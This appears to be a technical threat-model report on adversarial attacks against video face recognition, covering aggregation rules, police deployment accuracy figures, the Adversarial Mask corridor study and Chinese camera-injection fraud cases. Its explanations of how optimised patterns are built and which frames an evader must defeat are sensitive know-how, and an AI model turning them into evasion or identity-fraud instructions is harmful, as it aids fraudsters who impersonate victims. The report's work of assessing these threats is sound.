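# Adversarial attacks on face recognition in video: a threat model for surveillance and identity verification

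## How face recognition works on video and what counts as an attack

Face recognition software compares images of faces to establish who someone is. Much of its input is now video, which provides many images of a face, but some may be blurred, taken from a bad angle or blocked by other people. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the software reach the wrong decision about a person.

Three kinds of system differ enough to need separate threat models. A watchlist camera in a corridor compares every passer-by with a stored list of wanted people, most of whom don't want to be found. A door terminal checks the face of someone who wants to enter, with no guard nearby. In a remote identity check, a customer records a selfie video at home on their own phone, and a bank compares it with the photo on an identity document.

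### From camera to decision

The steps are much the same in all three. The camera records frames, and a detector searches each frame for a face and draws a box around it. Alignment software then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

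A neural network next turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that images of one person lie close together. The system compares this list with a stored one and gets a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system declares a match. A common score is cosine similarity, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, also use to measure how far an attack has moved a face:

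similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results; the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings usually hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the stored embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the same person's face on camera gives (2, 2, 1). Every embedding in this example has length 3 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the score is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89. A stranger whose face gives (1, −2, 2) scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts the first face and rejects the stranger. If the enrolled person wears something that shifts their embedding to (2, 2, −1), their score falls to 0.44 and the system no longer recognizes them. If the stranger can shift theirs to (1, 2, 2), their score rises to 0.89 and the system accepts them as the enrolled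 person.

An attacker can also evade recognition before the comparison starts, because the system computes no embedding for a face that the detector discards. Detectors have settings for minimum face size and for how directly the face must point at the camera. At a police deployment in Cardiff in August 2022, the cameras failed in the heat. The replacement produced smaller, less frontal faces, and recognition dropped markedly. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, restored it by loosening only the detection settings.

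On video, the system runs the whole sequence repeatedly for each person, so it also needs a rule for combining the frame scores into one decision.

### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Remote identity checks work this way, as do door terminals where the visitor first presents a card or code. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that checks whether a person is on a list. Watchlist cameras do this, as do door terminals that search all enrolled staff.

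Either task can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Scores for the two groups overlap because bad light or a turned head lowers genuine scores, and some different people look alike. In Mansfield's study, identical twins compared with each other scored in the range typical of two images of the same person. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

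False matches become more likely as the list grows. With a false match rate of one in a million, a single comparison at a door is very unlikely to produce one. Searching one face against 18,000 stored images takes 18,000 such comparisons, and if they are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1.8%. Evaluators of watchlist systems therefore count results per person walking past, measuring how often the system finds a listed person and how often it raises a false alert on someone who is not listed.

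The best public figures of this kind come from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. In July and August 2022, Mansfield's team mixed about 400 recruited people into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where together they passed the cameras about 4,000 times. The team then replayed the footage through NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using, against a watchlist of about 178,000 images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeated the test on the same footage with a competing product.

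| Software | Threshold | Listed people found, per pass | False alerts, per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoFace V4 | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| NeoFace V4 | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| NeoFace V4 | 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% |
| Apollo 4 | 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
| Apollo 4 | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| Apollo 4 | 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% |

The two vendors use different score scales, so a threshold can only be interpreted alongside the product's name. The false alert figures were also measured with an unusually long list. For a list of 10,000, Mansfield puts NeoFace at about one false alert in 6,000 passes, with looser detection settings that raised its hit rate at a threshold of 0.60 to 89%. Apollo 4 at a threshold of 55 produces about one false alert in 5,700 passes with a list of 18,000.

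Average false alert rates can conceal large differences between demographic groups. At threshold 45, Apollo 4 raised false alerts on 3.52% of passes by Black participants and 0.12% of passes by White participants. At threshold 63, it raised no false alerts for any participant. An impersonator's chance of a false match without any preparation therefore depends on their demographic group and on how low the operator has set the threshold.

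### Accuracy on unaltered faces

An 89% hit rate is lower than vendors usually advertise, and most of the gap comes from the setting. In Mansfield's study, the same matching software always ranked the right person first when given still photographs of the same people. That test was easier because matches did not have to pass a threshold, but crowds clearly caused some of the drop. The live system found 91% of listed people when the street was quieter and 85% when more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera. On the busiest day, it found only 77% of those shorter than 170 cm, presumably because taller people blocked the view.

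Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show a similar spread. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) evaluated 36 algorithms on video in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*. Even the most accurate found from about 60% to more than 99% of subjects, depending on the footage, according to the trade publication ID Tech. The software has improved greatly since then. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% in NIST's continuing one-to-many evaluation. That is a benchmark result, so a threat model should not use it as the miss rate of a camera over a busy corridor.

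The closest evidence for door terminals and remote checks comes from one-to-one tests. NIST fixes the false match rate, for instance at one in a million, and reports how many genuine pairs fail to match at that rate. ROC (2025), a US vendor, reports its results for visa and border photographs this way. Kilany and Mahfouz report a best verification accuracy above 98% on YouTube Faces, an older set of video clips, compared with more than 99.8% on a standard set of still photographs. Neither benchmark tests recognition in a dimly lit lobby or on a cheap phone.

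None of these results covers people who are trying to avoid recognition. Mansfield asked participants to walk normally and not look down at their phones, and says the study did not cover people who hide their faces. NIST also excluded evasion and one-to-one verification from its 2024 video evaluation. The UK participants had their watchlist photographs taken on the day they walked, so recognition would probably be less accurate with a real watchlist of older custody images.

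### How widely the systems are in use

Police watchlist cameras are the best documented. The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists close to 300 deployments in London between 6 January and 16 October 2026. Its estimates total roughly 4.6 million faces seen, with at least 17 false alerts, or about one per 270,000 faces. Most watchlists held between 17,000 and 18,800 images.

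Most of these cameras are mounted on vans, but fixed ones are spreading. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras mounted on street furniture, and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). Fixed cameras are planned next for the West End and Soho. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July and got one alert, which was wrong (Biometric Update, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*).

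False alert rates in such reports depend heavily on whether wrong alerts are divided by the number of faces or the number of alerts. Western Australia Police counted eight wrong alerts among more than 905,000 faces, which is 0.0009%. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives the number of alerts as 209, so nearly 4% of the alerts were wrong.

The logs' larger gap for studying evasion is that they record only alerts, so nobody knows how many listed people walked past without triggering one. The Metropolitan Police ran every 2026 deployment at a threshold of 0.64, where NeoFace missed 21% of listed people in Mansfield's test. Newer software or looser detection settings may have lowered that miss rate. If not, about one in five listed people would be missed even without trying to evade the system, and a disguise's effect should be measured as the increase over that rate.

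There appears to be no comparable public log for door terminals or selfie checks. Kilany and Mahfouz list access control, financial transactions, phone unlocking and border control among current uses. The list shows that the technology is common but does not measure how common it is.

### What counts as an attack

Attackers aim either to avoid being recognised (evasion) or to be recognised as one particular other person (impersonation). Evasion is usually easier, since any wrong answer will do. Terms vary between papers. Kilany and Mahfouz call the first aim "obfuscation", while Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, call it "dodging" and use "evasion" for any attack on a finished model, as opposed to one that corrupts its training data.

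Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. A presentation attack happens in front of a working camera, with a disguise, a printed pattern, a photo, a mask or a screen. An injection attack replaces the camera's output with other video before the system analyses it. Many systems add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. This check can stop a printed photo, but it does not identify the person, so someone wearing patterned glasses can still pass it.

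A separate matter is whether the attacker has optimised the attack against a model. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by such optimisation, so that the model makes a mistake. In the basic digital version, which Vakhshiteh and colleagues set out, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image x that alters the model's answer F:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

An altered image can look identical to the original, but changes that faint seldom survive printing and filming, so attacks on a real camera use a visible pattern on a small area. Wang and colleagues write this as x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p, where x is the original image, p is the pattern, and M equals 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find p. The attacker places the current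 pattern on images of the wearer, varies brightness, blur and distance at random to allow for real-world conditions, measures how well the model still recognises the face, then adjusts the pattern and repeats. A second term in the calculation keeps the pattern smooth and printable.

Many attacks involve no optimisation. These include a cap and a lowered head, a rubber mask, a photo held up to a terminal, a replayed recording, and most generated face-swap video, whose makers want a convincing likeness and don't need to use the recognition model. Nguyen and colleagues consider hand-designed disguises weak against the best current models. That may well be right for face paint and patterned scarves, but it offers little reassurance about disguises that cover the face, because they leave the model no facial features to compare. Attackers can also combine categories by injecting a video whose pixels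 they have optimised or by wearing an optimised pattern in front of the camera.

A threat model needs to cover masks and photos as well as optimised patterns. Masks and photos include the easiest attacks, which require no knowledge of the software, and optimised patterns can get past a guard or a liveness check without raising suspicion.

### What a threat model contains

Vakhshiteh and colleagues define a threat model as a formal statement of assumptions about the attacker's goals, strategy, knowledge and capabilities. In practice, it has to specify who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access, what they know about the system, what resources the attempt requires, and what result counts as success. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, while in a black-box attack they know little beyond its outputs.

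A wanted man who has to walk down a corridor with a watchlist camera tries to evade recognition. He can change his own face and clothing but cannot reach the camera or the network, knows nothing about the model, and will spend only about what a hat costs. He succeeds if no alert sounds during the entire walk. Someone impersonating an employee to get through a door needs the terminal to accept them only once, and may be able to try again the next day if it does not. A fraudster facing a remote identity check owns the phone that films them, so they have access to the camera, and they succeed when the bank opens the account.

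Published attack results leave the success condition unspecified more often than any other item. The usual measure, as Wang and colleagues give it, is the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the number tried. When each example is a single photograph, a 90% success rate is weak evidence that the attack would work for a man walking down a corridor, where the camera may record his face dozens of times.

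## From single frames to a decision: what the attacker has to achieve

A camera running at 25 frames a second records a face 300 times in 12 seconds. The rule for combining those frames into one decision determines how much of the recording an attacker has to control. A rule that makes evasion harder often makes impersonation easier.

### Four ways to combine frames

Under an any-match rule, the simplest kind, the system declares a match as soon as one frame reaches the threshold. An evader must therefore keep every frame below the threshold, while an impersonator needs only one frame that reaches it. The UK street tests worked roughly this way. Apollo 4 keeps only the highest-scoring match from each continuous appearance of a person, so the National Physical Laboratory counted a listed person as found if one frame scored high enough. In Mansfield's NeoFace test for the National Physical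 Laboratory (2023), the software ignored repeat alerts for the same person within 30 seconds, so that one walk did not produce several alerts.

Under a persistence rule, the system declares an identity only if at least k of the latest n consecutive frames match it, and it repeats this check each time a new frame arrives. An evader must keep the matches to k − 1 or fewer in every n-frame window, while an impersonator needs to reach k in only one.

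Under a majority vote over the whole recording, the system declares a match if more than half of the frames match. An evader has to prevent a match in at least half of the frames, and an impersonator has to produce one in more than half.

Other systems merge the embeddings of all the frames into one and compare that with the stored embedding, instead of counting frames. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes this as increasingly popular for video, including in surveillance and mobile authentication, where the merging has to happen as the frames arrive. One attraction is that merging requires fewer comparisons. *Neural Aggregation Network for Video Face Recognition*, by Yang, Ren and colleagues, points out that comparing two videos of n frames each, frame by frame, takes n² comparisons, while comparing two merged embeddings takes one. Against such a system, the attacker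 has to move the merged embedding across the threshold, regardless of how the individual frames score.

The table shows what each rule requires of an attacker in a recording of 300 frames. It assumes that all of the evader's unspoiled frames match and that none of the impersonator's unaltered frames do. The figures for averaging come from the three-number example in the previous section, which uses a threshold of 0.6.

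| Rule | Evader must spoil at least | Impersonator must win at least |
|---|---|---|
| Any single match | 300 frames | 1 frame |
| 7 of 10 consecutive frames | 120 frames, with 4 in every run of ten | 7 frames within one run of ten |
| Majority vote | 150 frames | 151 frames |
| Plain average of embeddings | 214 frames | 51 frames |

Changing from an any-match rule to a majority vote halves the number of frames an evader needs and multiplies the number an impersonator needs by 151. The averaging figures would be different with real embeddings, but they show that averaging can make evasion quite hard and still let an impersonator succeed with a sixth of the frames.

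The persistence rule can be easier on the evader than a majority vote, depending on how the spoiled frames are spread. Under a 7-of-10 rule, seven clear frames in a row, a little over a quarter of a second, are enough to identify someone. Under a majority vote, the same person could look straight into the camera for almost six seconds and still escape identification. The persistence rule also becomes easier for an impersonator to beat as the recording gets longer, because seven good frames are enough however long the recording is.

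The choice of rule also depends on how well it works when nobody is trying to fool the system. A bank can require most frames of a selfie video to match, since its real customers hold the phone still and look at it. A corridor camera may get only a few usable frames of a person on the watchlist who is not trying to hide, so a strict majority vote would miss many such people.

### What averaging and weighting do to an attack

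Averaging improves accuracy because much of what spoils a frame is random. Gong, Shi and Jain (2019), in *Video Face Recognition*, write the embedding of frame i as the person's true embedding μ plus an error ε:

fᵢ = μ + εᵢ

The average over N frames is then

r = μ + (1/N) Σ εᵢ

If the errors point in different directions, they cancel out as N grows, though Gong and colleagues note that they may not with few frames. They also fail to cancel if they all point the same way, and patterned masks and glasses are designed to make them do so. If the pattern adds roughly the same shift δ to every frame, the average becomes μ + δ + (1/N) Σ εᵢ, so averaging removes the blur but leaves the shift. Averaging should work better against an evader who relies on movement and awkward angles, because those errors vary from frame to frame.

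Most newer methods weight the frames by quality. The neural aggregation network of Yang and colleagues multiplies each frame's embedding fₖ by a learned list of numbers q to get a quality score eₖ, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

eₖ = q · fₖ

aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

r = Σ aₖ fₖ

The full version does this twice and computes the second q from the first result, so the weights can depend on whose face it is. The trained network gives low weight to faces that are blurred, partly covered, badly exposed or turned far from the camera.

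The exponential can put most of the weight on one image. In one of the published examples, a single image gets 63.6% and the other four get 16.0%, 13.8%, 3.5% and 3.1%. A standard measure of this concentration is the effective number of frames, 1 / Σ aₖ², which is about 2.2 for those five images. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) uses this number as a fraction of the total.

Weighting therefore makes the choice of frames matter more than their number. In the three-number example, a stranger is accepted if one altered frame carries 17% of the weight, and an evader is recognized if one clear frame carries 29%. The evader most needs to spoil the sharp, frontal frames, while an impersonator can concentrate on producing a few excellent ones.

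Gong and colleagues go further with C-FAN, which gives a separate weight to each of the 512 numbers in the embedding, because blur or a turned head may damage some of them and leave others usable. They tested it on surveillance video against the full set of enrolment photographs. Plain averaging ranked the right person first for 49.3% of the recordings, one weight per frame for 51.1%, and C-FAN for 53.0%. When they combined video from several viewpoints, C-FAN's figure rose to 96.0%. The extra views helped far more than the better weighting, so evasion is much harder for someone who passes several cameras if the system pools the footage.

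A weighting method can also weight a frame by how well it matches the others. Protsenko, Lehinevych and colleagues (2020), in *Self-attention aggregation network for video face representation and recognition*, found that their method gave low weight to frames of a different person mistakenly included in a recording, even when those frames were sharp. This might stop an impersonator who has only a few good frames among many bad ones. It could also help an evader whose disguise slips briefly, because the few clear frames would not match the rest.

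A system may also discard frames before merging the rest. Tu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a frame's embedding will lie closer to the right person than to anyone else, and kept only the frames that passed. They tested it on long-range surveillance video at a false match rate of one in a million. Filtering and weighting together raised the share of genuine comparisons that were accepted from 8.5% to 59.8% with a public model trained on web photographs, and from 75.0% to 88.9% with a model trained on similar surveillance footage.

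If no frame passes the filter, the system has nothing to compare. At a door or in a bank's identity check, it can refuse the person. A watchlist camera can't, so an evader whose frames all fail the filter walks past without triggering an alert. The same happens when the detector finds no face. Gong and colleagues' detector found only about 9 million of the 16 million faces in the surveillance footage they used, and 29 of the 79 drone recordings contained no detectable face.

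Yang and colleagues also compared several rules using the same recognition model. On a benchmark that mixes photographs and video frames, they set each rule's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 0.1% of comparisons between different people. At that setting, the rule that judges two sets of images by their most similar pair accepted only 3.8% of genuine comparisons, while averaging embeddings accepted 77.1% and the neural aggregation network accepted 86.0%. When they allowed 10% false accepts, all three rules accepted 97% to 98% of genuine comparisons. With up to 190 images in a set, two strangers will often have one pair that looks alike, so the most-similar-pair rule needs an extremely strict threshold to keep false accepts rare. The differences nearly disappeared on YouTube clips, whose frames vary little. There, the most-similar-pair rule reached 95.0% accuracy and the network reached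 95.7%.

All of these tests used ordinary footage, so the gains do not show that the systems resist attack. The part of the system that predicts quality is a trained model, so an attacker might be able to optimise a pattern that increases the weight given to frames containing it.

### The arithmetic if frames were independent

Suppose that f is the chance that one frame of a stranger falsely matches. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − f, and if the frames are independent, the chance that none of n frames does is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

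1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and 300 independent frames, an any-match rule would let about 26% of strangers (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) pass a one-to-one check without preparing anything. The problem is worse for watchlists. The previous section gave a 1.8% chance of a false match for one search of an 18,000-image list, and over 300 independent frames that chance would rise above 99%.

For a persistence rule, let p be the chance that a frame matches. The chance that one particular set of i frames matches and the other n − i do not is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!) ways to choose which i frames match. Adding up every outcome with at least k matches gives the binomial formula:

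P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Under a 7-of-10 rule, a face that matches in 30% of frames satisfies the rule in about 1.1% of ten-frame windows. There are 120 ways to choose seven frames out of ten, and each has a probability of 0.3⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.0075%, for a total of 0.90%. Eight, nine and ten matches add another 0.16%.

The formula exaggerates differences between frame-level match rates. A face that matches in 90% of frames meets the 7-of-10 threshold in 99% of windows, one that matches in 50% meets it in 17%, and one that matches in 30% meets it in only about 1%. An evader can therefore avoid a match in most windows by lowering the frame-level rate from 90% to 50%, without defeating the model in every frame.

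The rule should also nearly eliminate false matches. At f = 0.1%, the chance of seven or more in a window is about 10⁻¹⁹, so operators can combine a persistence rule with a lower threshold. If 1% of single frames falsely matched, an any-match rule would accept 95% of strangers over 300 independent frames, while a 7-of-10 window would accept a stranger with a probability of about one in a trillion.

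### Why real frames behave differently

Successive frames show the same face in the same light at almost the same angle, so if one matches, the next probably will too. Differences and resemblances between people also last for the whole recording, so a stranger who resembles someone on the watchlist does so in every frame.

In the extreme case, all the frames of a recording match or fail together. With f = 0.1%, the chance of a false match over 300 frames is then 0.1% under either rule, which is far below the 26% for the any-match rule with independent frames but far above the 10⁻¹⁹ for the persistence rule. Similarly, a face with a 30% chance of matching in each frame passes a 7-of-10 window 30% of the time instead of 1%. Real recordings lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and neither formula shows where.

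In the UK street tests, false matches clustered strongly by person. Apollo 4 raised seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, and three of the roughly 400 participants caused all of them. If every walk had carried the same risk, the seven alerts would very probably have come from six or seven different people. At a threshold of 45, it raised 48 false alerts, which came from 27 people. NeoFace raised two at a threshold of 0.62, both for the same person. One participant's still photographs scored above 0.6 against five different people on the list, and the National Physical Laboratory could not find out why.

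Clustering by person matters for impersonation because an attacker who can choose which employee to impersonate, or recruit the person who will stand at the door, may start with a resemblance that lasts through the whole recording. A persistence rule does little to stop such an attacker.

Results from Tu and colleagues suggest that successive frames repeat much of the same information. They identified people across several cameras, mainly by body shape and clothing. The typical recording had 205 usable body images in one dataset and 98 in the other, but using only 16 images per recording gave almost the same accuracy as using them all. Faces may behave differently, but 300 frames clearly don't provide 300 independent pieces of evidence. If they were equivalent to 15 independent frames, the 26% chance of a false match would fall to 1.5%.

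Extra frames still have some effect. When Mansfield's team loosened NeoFace's detection settings at a threshold of 0.60, the software processed more faces and found more of the listed people, but false alerts rose from ten to twelve in about 4,000 walks. Some of the additional faces were of poor quality and more likely to match the wrong person. More processing can also slow the software so that it analyses fewer frames per second. In the formulas, n is therefore the number of frames the system processes, which may be lower than the camera's frame rate implies.

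If another pedestrian briefly blocks the view, the software may split one walk into two appearances. This largely doesn't affect an any-match rule, but a persistence rule may have to restart its count, and a merged embedding will be based on fewer frames. Both effects could help an evader in a crowd.

### A corridor test with 30 people

In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) reported results for both single frames and whole recordings, so the two can be compared. They optimised a pattern for a fabric face mask that was meant to hide anyone who wore it, then tested it with a camera in a long corridor.

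Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked down the corridor seven times. They wore no mask on one walk and a disposable blue mask on another. On three more walks they wore control masks, one each printed with random colours, the lower half of a man's face and the lower half of a woman's face. The study included the printed faces because the optimised adversarial pattern also looked like part of a face. On the last two walks, the participants wore the adversarial pattern, printed once on paper and once on fabric.

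The system compared each detected face with the participants' stored embeddings. Zolfi and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.38, which gave a false match rate of 1% on a separate set of 1,000 people with digitally added masks. To limit false alarms, they counted a person as identified only if at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames matched. They also made evasion harder by building each stored embedding from two photographs of the person and a masked version of each. In an earlier digital test, including masked versions had raised the average similarity for a blue mask from 0.40 to 0.55.

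The table shows their results next to the binomial prediction for a single window. The frame-level rate counts only frames in which the detector found a face.

| Worn on the walk | Frames recognised | Chance of passing one 7-of-10 window if frames were independent | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% | 77% | at least 25 of 30 |
| Random colours | 54.76% | 26% | at least 25 of 30 |
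| Disposable blue mask | 53.04% | 23% | at least 25 of 30 |
| Printed male face | 30.85% | 1.3% | at least 25 of 30 |
| Printed female face | 28.36% | 0.8% | at least 25 of 30 |
| Adversarial fabric mask | 5.72% | 0.00002% | 1 of 30 |

The paper version of the adversarial mask worked slightly better than the fabric one, probably because the printer reproduced the colours less accurately on fabric. The system recognised wearers of the paper mask in 4.61% of frames.

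The model failed to recognise people wearing masks with printed faces in about 70% of frames, but the system still identified at least 25 of the 30 people over the whole walk. At most 17% of them therefore got down the corridor unidentified. A paper that reported only the per-frame figure could have claimed a 70% success rate for evasion.

Part of the gap comes from the number of windows. A recording of 100 frames contains 91 overlapping windows of ten, and the wearer has to escape identification in all of them. If the frames were independent and each matched 30% of the time, the system would have about a 30% chance of identifying the wearer in at least one window over 100 frames, and a 67% chance over 300. Reaching a rate of 25 people out of 30 would take about 480 frames. Zolfi and colleagues do not report how many frames each walk produced, so the number of windows might account for the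 printed-face results if the walks were long and the system processed every frame.

An independent 5.72% chance of recognition in each frame can't account for the one person identified in the adversarial mask. At that rate, a window of ten frames would identify the wearer about once in five million times. Even with 480 frames per walk, the chance that the system would identify any of the 30 people is only about 0.2%. The recognised frames must have clustered, either in one stretch of a walk or in one person's recording. For example, if the model recognised 29 people in 4% of frames and one person in 55%, the average would still be 5.7%, and that person would have little chance of escaping identification. Clustering probably helped the system against the printed faces too, since a wearer who looked straight at the camera for a second could easily have produced seven matches in a row.

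The difference between 1 and 25 people out of 30 is too large to be chance, but the exact rate is uncertain. For one identification in 30, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 17%. Each person wore each mask only once, so the experiment can't show whether the same person would be caught on every walk or anyone might be caught occasionally.

Two features of the test favoured the attacker. First, it was white-box, since the researchers had optimised the pattern against the same model that the corridor system used. Zolfi and colleagues later found a similar effect when they ran faces cropped from the same footage through other models offline, but those were research models of related design. Second, the corridor model dates from before 2022 and was not designed for masked faces, so a current commercial system could perform quite differently. Even the old model recovered much of its accuracy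 when the researchers digitally replaced the mask with a plain blue one, a defence discussed in a later section.

These limits affect how far the 1-in-30 result applies elsewhere, but in any setting the per-frame match rate alone doesn't determine how many people are identified. In a recording of 200 frames, a rate of 5.72% means about 11 matches. A 7-of-10 rule identifies the person if those 11 come in a row, but not if they are spread evenly. The same average could therefore mean identifying all 30 participants or none of them. Even a face that matches in 60% of frames is not identified if there are never more than six matches in any ten consecutive frames.

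A frame-level success rate therefore doesn't give the chance of getting through a corridor, a door or an identity check unless the order of the matches is also known. Counting successes over whole recordings, using the assessed system's own combination rule, is more reliable. The section on testing whole recordings returns to this with a 39-person disguise study.

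## Who would attack, and what they want

How reliable an attack has to be depends on who uses it. A wanted man who passes a camera every morning has to evade it every time. A disguise that works on 90% of walks would give him only a 35% chance of doing that for ten days (0.9¹⁰). An impersonator at a door terminal has to succeed only once, so an attack that works on 10% of tries would give a 65% chance of getting in within ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.

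Money and punishment matter too. An attacker who weighs costs against gains will make an attempt when

p · V > c + q · L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of success, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that it leads to a penalty, and L is the loss from that penalty. For someone attacking a bank from home, c and q are both small, so an attempt may be worthwhile even if p is very low. For a wanted man walking past a camera with officers nearby, failure usually means arrest, so q is close to 1 − p.

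### People avoiding a watchlist

Most fugitives trying to get past a camera unnoticed have little money and no technical skill, and a cheap disguise may not be enough. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, a disposable mask hid few of its wearers, while a mask printed with an optimised adversarial pattern hid all but one. Few fugitives could design such a mask, but one skilled person could sell them copies, so an operator shouldn't rely on the wearer's lack of skill to prevent this attack.

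Fugitives get almost no chance to test a disguise. If the system misses them, they don't learn whether the disguise worked or whether they would have been missed anyway, and if it recognises them, an officer stops them. Someone facing a long sentence may avoid the camera by taking another street. People who do this never appear in the footage, so the system's measured miss rate doesn't include them.

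A customer banned from a shop usually risks only being asked to leave if the system recognizes them, so they can return the next day in a different hat and find out by trial and error what works. They may therefore learn more about the system's weaknesses than a fugitive, who has far more at stake.

### Protesters, privacy and the dispute over evasion

A protester may wear the same mask so that the police, an employer or a foreign government can't find out that they attended. Their budget is usually small, but protest groups share advice and some have technically skilled members. They may face cameras several times a year. Depending on the country, a protester who is recognised may face no consequences, or may lose their job or their freedom. In some places, covering the face at a protest is itself an offence.

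People who are not protesting may also want to avoid recognition. *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (人民日报 [People's Daily], 2025) described a Chinese home-renovation company whose shop cameras recorded customers' faces without their knowledge. The company could then tell which branches a customer had visited, how often, and how they had bargained. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said this clearly violated the rule that companies must inform people and get their consent. A customer who wore patterned glasses to avoid recognition in one of those shops would still count as an attacker in most of the technical literature.

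People who see evasion as a threat to policing point out that the police have a reason to look for the people on watchlists. The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests. A mask that hides protesters would work just as well for violent offenders, and whoever publishes a working design can't control who uses it.

People who see evasion as self-protection reply that the cameras scan everyone to find a few people, without their consent. False alerts also affect people who are not on the watchlist, and at a low threshold Apollo 4 raised them far more often for Black participants than for White ones. An operator can also add new kinds of people to a watchlist later, and they cannot replace their faces.

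Much of the disagreement depends on what happens to the footage. When an unlisted person evades a live watchlist camera, the police lose no arrest, because the correct result was no alert. The disguise makes a difference if it prevents a false alert, or if the operator keeps the video and later searches it for people who were not on the original list. A critic will see that later search as the surveillance the disguise was meant to prevent, while a detective may see it as the best chance of identifying a suspect. If many people wore disguises, listed people would also blend in more easily, so a disguise can make the system less useful even if its wearer is of no interest to the police.

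The harms a threat model counts affect which defences look worthwhile. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 50 of them are on the watchlist, and 5 of those 50 have covered their faces. Suppose 1% of everyone else has a covered face, because of cold weather, illness, religion or a dislike of cameras. If officers stop everyone whose face the software can't read, they will stop the 5 listed people and about 1,000 others. This means five fewer misses if missed suspects are the only harm counted, but a threat model that also counts intrusion has to include about 200 unnecessary stops for each suspect found.

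Anyone writing a threat model for a public camera should therefore count both kinds of harm and state who decided how to weigh them. The dispute matters less for a bank's identity check, because a customer who doesn't want the software to recognise them can usually abandon the application.

### Fraudsters

A fraudster wants to take over someone else's account or open one in a false name. If they can't get into one victim's account, they can try another. They face a penalty only if investigators later trace them.

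The largest sum in the cases below comes from Shanghai. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes two people who began using false video in 2018 to get into the local government's tax system. They bought other people's identity details and photographs, turned the photographs into moving faces, and replaced the camera's output with the result. They then set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients. The entry credits a security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group and says the pair fraudulently collected $77 million. The face value of fraudulent invoices can be far higher than the criminals' profit, so anyone using that figure to estimate losses should first check it against court or prosecution records.

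The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a better documented case in 2026. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), a China National Radio report, gives only the defendants' surnames, Zhang and Wang. The two took phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details from a foreign social media app and made face-swap videos that nodded and blinked on request. They also altered a phone so that a shopping platform received these videos instead of the camera's picture. After getting into users' accounts on the platform, they sold the users' delivery addresses and shopping-basket contents. They also charged other people a fee for passing identity checks under false names.

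The court held at first instance that the pair had violated the personal information rights of a large, unspecified group of people and harmed the public interest. It ordered a public apology and damages of 5,857 yuan. *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差*, a commentary for People's Daily Online (金, 2026), puts the number of accounts at nearly 30, which makes the damages about 200 yuan per account. These were public-interest damages, so they don't indicate the criminal penalty for this kind of fraud.

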